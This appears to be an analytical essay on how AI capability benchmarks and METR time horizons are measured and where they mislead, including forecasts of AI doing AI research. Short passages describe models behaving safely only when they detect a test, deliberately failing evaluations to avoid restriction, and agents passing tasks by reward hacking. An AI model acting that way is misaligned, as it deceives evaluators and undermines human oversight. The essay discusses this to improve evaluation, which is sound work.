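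A score also depends on the harness. GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%, came from the same model on the same day, and both can be right. A standard harness lets researchers compare models under equal conditions, while one designed by the developer shows more about what the model can do with software that suits it. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, uses a standard harness. For oversight, the higher figure deserves more weight, because a company's own researchers will use the harness that works best.

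Finally, a model may recognise that it is taking a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked models to tell the two apart. Given one random example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

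Knowing that it is being tested has little effect on a model's mathematics score if the model tries equally hard either way, but it can greatly distort tests of conduct. A model that follows rules only when it detects a test would look safer than it is, because it would score well and then break the rules in use. A model could also fail a test deliberately if a high score would lead its developer to restrict it, which would make it look less capable than it is.

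### Whether the test measures the ability in its name

Even a score without any of these faults may not measure the ability the benchmark is named after. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The University of Sydney (2026) gives the example of the bar exam, which law graduates must pass before they can practise. People who pass generally understand the law well enough to apply it at work. But the exam was not designed to show that a language model that answers correctly can also counsel a nervous client or use judgement in an ambiguous case.

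A law exam might predict which models do better legal work, so the University of Sydney goes too far in calling the use of human tests for AI fundamentally misleading. But showing that it does requires comparing models' exam results with their results on real cases. Evidence that the exam predicts how well people do legal work isn't enough, because people and models learn the answers in different ways.

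Many benchmarks lack such evidence. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found recurring weaknesses in how researchers defined the ability in question, chose tasks and scored results. Only about 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests to compare models. A test that doesn't define "reasoning" can still rank models consistently, but nobody can say whether a different test of reasoning should give the same ranking.

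The preference for tasks that a program can check also creates a bias that careful scoring cannot remove. Suppose a program can check half the tasks in a job, and a model succeeds at 90% of those and 40% of the rest. The model will score 90% on a benchmark made of checkable tasks, although it succeeds at only 65% of the whole job. If more training raises its success rate on the checkable tasks to 98% and doesn't change its rate on the rest, its benchmark score rises by eight points, but its success rate on the whole job rises by only four.

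Lee expects the gap between the abilities researchers can measure and the ones they care about to grow as models take on tasks that last weeks or months. If a company can't tell which of two research managers made better decisions last year, it can't score an AI on the same decisions.

### Average scores and reliability

Most benchmarks report the average success rate of a single attempt, but people often need a system that succeeds every time. If a model has a 95% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, it succeeds four times in a row with probability 0.95⁴, or 81%. It succeeds at least once in four attempts with probability 1 − 0.05⁴, or 99.999%. The same model looks almost perfect or rather unreliable, depending on which figure the tester reports.

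Which success rate matters depends on whether anyone can recognise a success. If a program can check a proof, a researcher can run the model four times and keep an attempt that passes. No such check exists for a summary of the evidence for a research idea, so one failure in twenty may go unnoticed. Failure is also more likely on long tasks. A chain of 20 steps, each with a 95% chance of success, works without error only 36% of the time, although an agent that corrects its own mistakes will do better.

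*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) measured this kind of reliability on simple questions. Its 544 questions are in groups of four closely related ones. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models answered 96 to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. They all scored 100% on a lenient measure, which gives credit for at least one success in four, but between 80.5 and 92.4% on a strict measure, which requires consistent success across a group. The least reliable of the 18 models scored about 80 percentage points lower on the strict measure than on the lenient one.

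For the best models, occasional, unrelated errors would produce a drop of about this size. With a 96% success rate per attempt, four independent attempts all succeed 85% of the time, and with a 98% rate they do so 92% of the time. But chance alone does not explain where the errors fall, since visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text. A user who avoided images would therefore find these models more reliable than the overall score suggests.

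The exam also exaggerates how often models fail at simple things. Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts, and that people would be surprised to see a model get wrong. The exam supports the claim that very capable models still make elementary mistakes. To learn how often they do so in ordinary use, researchers would need a random sample of ordinary questions. They would also need to put the same four questions to individual people, who also make mistakes.

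### Two tests of professional work

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, tests models on the work products of various professions. OpenAI says that experts in each field write the tasks privately, which reduces contamination, and that trained reviewers judge the whole product. This avoids the narrow automatic tests that made SWE-bench unreliable, but expert graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time on a selected subset of the tasks, according to the business site Under30CEO. A small difference between two models' scores could therefore come from the choice of grader.

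GDPval also puts all the necessary information in the prompt. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call it "woefully inadequate" for current models because OpenAI designed it before agents were in common use. Their own test, which the research firm SemiAnalysis launched in November 2026, puts agents into simulated workplaces for up to eight hours. In a finance task, the agent joins a mock deal in which a fund buys a majority stake in a snack company, and it must find the relevant facts among roughly 2,000 files.

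SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard covers 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and recursive self-improvement. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 12.0%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance. A model that can answer bar exam questions may therefore fail every legal task on a more realistic test.

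GDPx differs from GDPval in its fields, difficulty, time limit and grading, as well as in how messy its tasks are, so comparing the two cannot show whether agents fail because real workplaces are messy. A better experiment would give agents the same deal twice, once with all 2,000 files and once with only the relevant pages. If scores rose sharply the second time, finding the information would be the main obstacle.

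The scores are also low partly because Kan and colleagues wanted tasks that current models could rarely solve, so that the test would stay useful for comparing future models. A result of 12% on tasks chosen for their difficulty does not mean that agents can do 12% of professional work. Scores have still risen quickly. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 19.3% within the same month. SemiAnalysis has an interest in presenting its test as better than GDPval, but it also published the results that show this rise.

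Some models come with safety filters, classifiers that block requests that look dangerous. A blocked task counts as a failure, so the filters can lower a model's ranking. Tamindir reports that GPT-6 Astra moved from third place to first when SemiAnalysis left out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, the three fields in which the filters sometimes intervene. Kan and colleagues consider both rankings defensible. The full ranking is more useful to customers, who will have to work with the filters, while a test in which the filters don't intervene is more useful to someone who wants to know what the developer's own staff could do with an unfiltered model.

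The grading rule can change a score even more. Google DeepMind and Artificial Analysis developed another test of professional work, the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark, with experts from 83 occupations. In one of its 200 tasks, an agent must compare a building's floor plans, sections and elevations and find where they contradict one another. The best model scored 56.6%, but *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (Spider's Web, 2026) explains that this is the average weighted share of the harder requirements that a model met, rather than the share of flawless projects. A report that met nine of ten equally important requirements would score 90% under such a rule and zero under an all-or-nothing rule. GDPx uses all-or-nothing grading by default in law and finance, so some of the work that scored zero there may still be partly useful.

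### The case for a general ability

The best evidence for the second premise is that models' scores on different benchmarks correlate. A model that does well on mathematics usually does well on programming and science questions too. People's results on different mental tests also correlate, and psychologists summarise them in a single number such as an IQ.

Epoch AI does the same for models with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), one score per model estimated from many benchmarks. The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows the formula

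score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. When capability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. Nobody observes C, D or a directly. Epoch AI's software looks for the values that best reproduce all the known scores together.

This lets researchers compare models that were never run on the same benchmark. Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks. On the easier one, an old model scores 50% and a newer model scores 88%. According to the formula, the newer model is two units more capable. On the harder benchmark, the newer model scores 27% and the newest scores 73%, another difference of two units. The newest model is therefore four units above the old one. The formula also predicts that the old model would score about 5% on the harder benchmark, and researchers can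 check that prediction by running the old model on it.

If predictions of this kind succeed across many fields, a high score on one benchmark is evidence about performance on the others. Such a correlation supports general ability more strongly than any single result does. Contamination alone is unlikely to explain it, since leaked answers to one test should not help with another. The correlation may still have causes that do not apply to all kinds of work. Developers train large models on mathematics, code and science at the same time, so those abilities could improve together while others lag behind. Most benchmarks also consist of checkable tasks, and a correlation among them cannot establish how models perform on tasks that cannot be checked.

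Correlations also describe how models differ from one another, so they do not measure abilities that all models lack. Every model scored zero on the legal tasks in GDPx at launch, so those tasks could not weaken the correlation. Models can therefore show a strong general factor and still share large gaps. A high overall score can hide individual weaknesses as well. GPT-6.2 Astra led GDPx in late November, but Kan and colleagues described it as bad at software engineering.

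### Whether the index has equal units

Many claims about AI progress, such as that AI improved twice as fast this year as last year, require more than a ranking. They require a scale on which each unit represents the same amount of ability. The ECI's units come from its formula, so they may not represent equal amounts of ability, even though the scale looks as if they do.

The three models in the example are at 0, 2 and 4 on the index, so the two steps between them are equal. If we replace each capability C with c = e^C and each difficulty D with d = e^D, the formula becomes score = c / (c + d), which predicts the same score as before for every model on every benchmark. But the models are now at 1, 7.4 and 54.6, and the second step is more than seven times as large as the first. Both scales fit every benchmark result equally well, so the results can't be used to choose between them. Whether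 progress was steady or explosive therefore depends on which scale the researcher chose before looking at the data.

Changing the zero point or multiplying every value by the same positive number does not affect which of two gains is larger, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not affect which of two days had the larger rise in temperature. Epoch AI made such a change when it moved GPT-5's score from 2.7 to 150. Replacing C with e^C can change which gain is larger, because it stretches some parts of the scale more than others.

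Benchmarks differ in their value of a, so one extra unit of capability raises a model's odds of success by more on some tests than on others. If designers could give every benchmark the same a, one unit would multiply the odds by the same factor on every test. The unit would then have a fixed meaning, but it would still measure success at answering test questions, and doubling the odds of a correct answer in mathematics need not double the value of a mathematician's work.

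Designers write new benchmarks to distinguish between current models, and since 2024 many of these have focused on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, the same skills that developers were improving at the time. Part of the faster rise in the ECI since 2024 could therefore come from a change in what the index measures. Nobody has shown that this explains the acceleration, but the index alone is not enough to rule it out. The same doubt applies to Anthropic's own version, the AECI.

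The objection doesn't apply to every comparison of speed. Suppose one company's models take six months to rise from 150 to 160 on the index, and another company's take twelve. The first company's models rose twice as fast, whatever the units mean, because both companies covered the same range. The objection does apply when comparing one company's progress in two successive years, because its models cover a different part of the scale each year. It therefore applies to METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved faster since October 2025.

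### What one can infer from a score

If one model scores well above another on the same benchmark, with comparable harnesses and no access to the answers, it is probably better at tasks like those in the test. The gap must be large enough to rule out luck. Opus 5.5's lead of 1.1 points over Gemini 4 Carbon on GDPx is about two of the 206 tasks, and a second run could easily reverse it. A model that also leads on tests from other fields is more likely to do well on a new test of the same general type.

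Success on a benchmark is stronger evidence about an agent's ability than failure. An agent that solves a problem without cheating shows that it can do so with those tools and in that amount of time. A failure may be due to a broken test, a poor harness, a safety filter or the agent failing on purpose. A low score is therefore only weak evidence that a system can't do something dangerous. People who want to rely on a system should put more weight on how often it fails unnoticed.

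When GDPx launched, GPT-6 Astra scored highest in the field of recursive self-improvement. This is good evidence that it was better than the other models tested at the tasks in that field. How much of a research project it could take over depends on how closely those tasks resemble the whole project, including choosing what to study and judging results that no program can grade.

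## Measuring AI by the length of human work it can complete

Unlike the ECI, which has no natural unit, METR's measure uses human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The horizon measures task difficulty, and the model usually finishes several times faster than the person. Hours have a fixed meaning, but equal increases in task length are not necessarily equal increases in ability.

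### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, took people a few seconds. A 56-minute task was to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and write a program to do it. An eight-hour task was to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, aiming for 30 times its original speed.

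METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It hires professionals who average about five years of relevant experience, generally gives them the same instructions as the AI agents, and asks them to work as quickly as possible. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the length of most tasks is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the geometric mean is four hours, because four is twice two and half of eight. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took when checking the task.

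Failed human attempts don't count towards a task's length. On the two sets of tasks that take a minute or more, METR's testers succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts, or 51%. Some who failed would presumably have finished with more time, so the recorded lengths may be too short for the hardest tasks. The testers' success rate also makes the 50% standard for models less lenient than it sounds.

METR then runs each model six times on every task, in a harness that gives it tools and limits its time and the amount of text it can produce. Finally, software fits a curve to the successes and failures:

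p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b · log₂(H / t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the time the task takes people, H is the model's 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as the one behind the ECI, but Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, while METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes people.

On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These two points determine the whole curve. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so b · log₂(289/27) must equal ln 4, or 1.39. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes 3.42 doublings, so b is 1.39/3.42, or about 0.4. Each doubling of a task's length therefore cuts the odds of success by about a third.

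An eight-hour task lasts 480 minutes, which is 0.73 doublings beyond the horizon. The formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(0.405 × 0.73)), or a 43% chance of success. The curve is so flat that the model would fail a tenth of seven-minute tasks but, if the curve held that far, still complete 22% of 40-hour tasks.

A flat curve also makes the horizon sensitive to small errors in the measured success rate. If the model's true success rate on 289-minute tasks was 55% instead of 50%, its horizon was about 407 minutes, or 40% longer.

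### How fast horizons have grown

Kwa and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take skilled people that long. The longest 50% horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizons were about a fifth as long but grew at a similar rate.

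In January 2026, METR (2026) revised the measure, expanding it to 228 tasks and raising the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table shows how the revision changed the 50% horizons of five models, in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. These values predate a March 2026 correction to the curve fitting, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

| Model and release | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
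|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3, April 2025 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

The revision made progress look faster, shortening the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, although METR was mostly measuring the same models. GPT-4's estimated horizon fell and the newer models' estimates rose, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

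The choice of starting year matters even more. After the revision, the doubling time was 196 days when the trend was measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. At those rates, the horizon would become about 4, 7 or 17 times as long in a year.

Results from the next models supported the faster rates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says that in January, before she worked at METR, she expected the best horizon to be about 24 hours at the end of the year, with only a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. By early March, METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

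*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, is METR's latest update. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It gives the week as a round figure, without a confidence interval.

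A doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is tenfold growth in a year. This is slower than January's estimate for growth since 2024 but faster than its estimate for growth since 2023. The update is therefore evidence that horizons are still growing quickly, but not that their growth is speeding up.

Forecasts of when AI will reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, have moved earlier as the estimated growth rate has risen. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' extrapolation gave a date between late 2028 and early 2031. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* used a doubling time of four months and gave the end of 2027. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon was 40 hours at its release in September 2026, a doubling every 3.6 months would move the date to spring 2027. All of these forecasts assume that a trend measured mostly on tasks that take minutes or hours will continue for tasks that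 take weeks.

### Why the longest horizons are uncertain

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Suppose a model solves most tasks of up to 16 hours, and the suite has hardly any longer ones. A curve that falls to 50% at 20 hours may then fit the results almost as well as one that falls to 50% at 60 hours.

METR had run into this problem by February 2026. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its upper end was more than 12 times its lower end, compared with about four times for GPT-5. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was double that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but Lee notes that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR described even the revised suite as nearly saturated. In May it added a warning that measurements above 16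 hours are unreliable.

The AI critic Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the tasks were too easy for Mythos Preview only under the 50% standard. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the model's horizon at four hours under the stricter 80% standard, well within the range of the tasks. 80% horizons are therefore a safer basis for comparing the best models of early 2026.

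Marcus would also like to see results at 95% or 99%, which are much harder to measure. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 gives a 99% horizon of about seven seconds. To check such a figure, METR would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result.

Human completion times are also harder to measure for longer tasks. Having three people attempt a week-long task takes up to three weeks of skilled work in total, and some of them may fail. In January, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November suite are estimates.

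Errors in these estimates distort the trend if they grow with the length of the task. If the estimates were right for one-hour tasks but double the true length for week-long ones, the newest models' horizons would also be double their true length, and the trend would include one doubling that never happened. The measured horizon doubled only about three times between Opus 4.5, at five hours, and GPT-6 Astra, at forty. If one of those doublings was false, the true doubling time over that period would be 50% longer than the measured one.

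Cheating also makes the measurements uncertain. METR's reviewers look for reward hacking and rescore the runs where they find it, but have to decide how to count those runs. In June 2026, METR gave three values for GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon, depending on how it counted cheating, and cautioned that the figures were not robust.

The way METR counts cheating can greatly change an agent's measured time horizon. Suppose, for example, that an agent makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks. Four succeed honestly, four fail and two pass by cheating. The success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR leaves those attempts out and 60% if cheating counts as success. If the agent's success rate falls as slowly with task length as that of Opus 4.5, the corresponding 50% time horizons are four, eight and sixteen hours. The four-hour figure may be too low, because the agent might have solved some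 of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it had found no shortcut.

### Objections to the tasks and the human testers

The *AI 2027* forecasters have called METR's measure the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks it is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers, partly because the tasks are unrealistic. A program can score all of them, a single mistake rarely ruins the result, and the agent doesn't have to deal with anyone else. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged these differences and rated their tasks on 16 kinds of messiness. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, which Witkin believes should have been the main result.

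The 30% figure is out of date because it covers only models released up to early 2025. Kwa and colleagues also found that models were improving at similar rates on messier and cleaner tasks. This weakens Witkin's case against the trend, but he is right that the headline time horizons overstate what models can do in messy work. METR's later research supports him, since agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring.

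Witkin's main objection concerns the people who set the human times. METR recruited them mostly through its employees' professional networks, and he calculates that each task had only about three successful attempts. With so few, the estimated length of any one task may be far off. But a horizon depends on all the tasks, so random errors partly cancel out.

A bias that all the testers shared would not cancel out. If they all took twice as long as other engineers, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be. The doubling time would still be right, because an apparent rise from one hour to two would really be a rise from half an hour to one. METR describes its testers as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and does not claim that they represent all engineers.

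Witkin adds that METR paid testers by the hour, which rewarded slow work. But testers could earn bonuses for finishing, and for finishing fastest. On a task that took people four hours on average, someone paid $80 an hour would earn an extra $320 for being fastest, compared with $80 for working an hour longer. Testers with a chance of being fastest therefore had a good reason to hurry, but the bonus did little for those who expected to lose.

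The tasks may also be contaminated. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 groups of tasks in the main set, and 11 of those 35 had public solutions. METR keeps most of its tasks private, but that doesn't help if a solution was already online. Memorised answers could make the measured horizons too long, but they would create a false trend only if they helped each new model with longer tasks than the one before. Witkin does not show that this happened. METR could test it by comparing the trends on tasks with and without public solutions.

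### What a horizon of a working week does not mean

METR compares its testers to new hires or freelancers who have never seen the project before, so a horizon of a working week does not mean that a model can replace an experienced employee for a week. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If that ratio held for longer tasks, someone who knew the project could do a newcomer's 40 hours of work in two to eight hours. The ratio is probably smaller for long tasks, because a newcomer learns about the project during the week.

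A model's chance of success can also vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of a little over two hours on the original tasks. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. People who know which kinds of task a model reliably completes can therefore delegate such tasks even when they are much longer than its 80% horizon.

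A long task must be a single connected piece of work. By METR's definition, a thousand separate one-hour math problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time. A typical long task is more like repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

Horizons also vary between fields. METR found similar exponential growth outside software but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even within AI research, METR staff judged that none of the evaluations models designed in the November tests were useful, and OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help.

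## How much AI research AI systems can do

The argument's third premise is that AI systems' ability on benchmarks extends to AI research. Evaluators have tested this with exercises that resemble research, which allow a direct comparison with human experts. AI companies have also begun to measure what agents do in company laboratories. These data come from real research, but outsiders can rarely check them.

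### RE-Bench and the value of extra time

METR published RE-Bench in November 2024 to compare agents with human experts on AI research engineering. In each of its seven problems, the participant tries to get the best score from a scoring program. One problem is to make a small program run faster on an AI chip. Another is to use small experiments to predict the best settings for a training run too large to try. According to Second Thoughts, METR designed the problems so that most experts could make progress in eight hours. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. Of these attempts, 82% scored above zero and 24% matched or beat METR's own strong solution.

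Whether the agents beat the experts depended on the time limit. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as a person, but they gained much less from extra time. A person probably spends much of the first two hours reading the code, so a short limit understates their ability.

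The 32 hours were split into several separate attempts, and only the best one counted. An expert who spent four days on one problem could use what they learned on the first day, so the test may understate how much people gain from more time.

The agents of 2024 are now several generations old, but METR found a similar pattern in 2026 when it compared budgets instead of hours. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

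METR tested AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each further 1% cut took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500. At that rate, people would cut the time by about 4% for $10,000. Six models started from the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 cut the time by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The highest expenditure horizon of any model was $3,300.

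The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many were not very original. Two of the most active volunteers told METR that most of their time had gone into ideas that failed. An agent can quickly try familiar ideas that need few resources, which may explain why it does well on a small budget. Once those run out, progress depends more on guessing which unfamiliar idea is worth a week of work.

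Newer models may do better than these six, but even a perfect result on either test wouldn't show that a model can choose a research problem or judge what counts as an improvement. METR chose the problem, and a program scored the results.

### How Anthropic measures its own research

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work counted as led by Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models as the raters, and who led a project is often debatable. Suppose a researcher chooses a question, Claude designs and runs experiments for three days, and the researcher rejects its conclusion. One rater might say Claude led the work because it did nearly all of it, while another might say the researcher did because they made the important decisions.

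The share of projects led by AI can also rise without AI replacing any human work. Suppose people lead 100 projects a month, and agents then make it easy to run 35 more that nobody would have bothered with before. If Claude leads those 35, its share is 35 of 135, or 26%, but people still lead 100. To tell whether Claude replaced human work or added to it, one would need to know how much work people led in February and August, and how valuable the additional work was.

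According to The Indian Express, METR spent 11 weeks investigating at Anthropic and found that human researchers remained in control and used AI mostly as a research assistant. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. These findings are compatible with Anthropic's figure, since Claude can lead a supervised project, but it would be a mistake to read the 26% as research that ran without people. METR notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

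### How OpenAI measures its own research

OpenAI measures how often agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. Its November 2026 post reports that in October, agents working on their own completed 46% of tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks estimated at four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Such omissions can hide a wide range of possible success rates. For example, if the classifier couldn't decide on a third of the tasks and counted 46% of the others as successes, the true success rate could be anywhere from 31%, if all the undecided tasks failed, to 64%, if they all succeeded. Tasks with an unclear outcome probably also require the most judgement, so leaving them out favours work that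 is easy to check.

The overall success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in only 25% of those that involved writing inference software, the code that runs a finished model for its users. If researchers gave agents equal numbers of the two, the overall rate would be 52%. If researchers learned from experience and made 80% of the tasks monitoring, the rate would rise to 68% even though the agents had not improved. Researchers may also give better agents harder work, which would hide part of the improvement. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a change in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise.

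The low rate for inference software is surprising, because a program can check much of this work, including whether the software runs, how fast it is and whether its output is right. Automatic checks help developers train agents but don't guarantee success. Inference software has to work with a large body of existing code and specialised hardware, so an agent may need a lot of knowledge that isn't in the request. The tasks may also be longer than the monitoring tasks.

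We can estimate a rough time horizon for each month by fitting the kind of curve METR uses to OpenAI's four success rates. We place the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of their ranges. The October curve reaches 50% success at about 2.2 hours and 80% at about 16 minutes. The March curve reaches 50% at 51 minutes and 80% at 13 minutes. The 80% values are much less certain because they require extending the curves from tasks that take hours to tasks that take minutes.

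This gives a way to assess OpenAI's September claim that it has an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If the October curve holds for longer tasks, an agent would complete about 17% of three-day tasks without help. OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, so a low rate of unaided success doesn't contradict the claim. But the definition sets no minimum success rate, so a system that completed one in six of these tasks would meet it as well as one that completed nearly all of them.

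Over the six months covered by the September post, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Human interns also need help, so how the system compares with an intern in saving researchers' time depends on how long each intervention takes and whether the agent notices that it needs one. OpenAI has not published data on either.

The time agents spend working is a weaker measure of how much research they do. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, and by October the figure was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per calendar day. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the company had not shown that 3.1 times as much agent work produces 3.1 times as much science. An agent that fails nine times before it succeeds works far more hours than one that succeeds on the first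 try.

### Research that no program can score

A more direct test is to give agents a complete research question and ask experts to judge the resulting paper. Kirgis and colleagues did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), using questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so that the agents could not find the answers online. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both papers. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar result.

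Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents produce acceptable research. The original authors know their questions unusually well, but they may prefer their own way of answering them. A stronger study would mix agents' papers with human ones on the same questions and give them to reviewers who didn't know which were which. It would also show how many of the human papers the reviewers rejected, which is useful to know because leading conferences turn down most submissions. Still, both agents completed the engineering, but their papers as a whole were not acceptable. Tests like RE-Bench, which score only the engineering, could not have detected that failure.

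METR's November 2026 tests, by Kinniment and colleagues, included two tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which is part of METR's own work, and METR's researchers scored the designs. A good evaluation must measure something worth knowing, be hard to pass by a trick, and still distinguish between models a year later. A program can't check any of these when the design is submitted.

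AI models may have gone from designing poor evaluations to designing passable ones within a year, without yet producing one that METR would want to use. In its summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Newsroom America reports that METR employees did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful. It also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 now reach a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These statements would seem to conflict if the bar were usefulness, but they are consistent if the bar is lower, for example if a design only has to be a competent answer to the assignment.

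In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Evaluating an argument without an answer key resembles much of what a senior researcher does, such as deciding whether an experiment supports its conclusion. But other people presumably decide which scores are right, so a model that judged arguments well but differently from most people would do badly. The result is therefore good evidence that models do not yet reproduce expert judgement, but weaker evidence that their judgement is worse.

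Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind METR's tests, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. An expert must spend time scoring each design, and experts may disagree or become stricter as they see better work.

### Whether real research horizons are far shorter

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, technology writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published on their own employees' tasks. Agents reached 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam raised the OpenAI figure to allow for impossible or ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

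Naam compares these times with the horizons predicted by the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Among models that METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with about every five points on the index. Extending this rule gives horizons of roughly six hours at Google and nine hours at OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long as the real ones.

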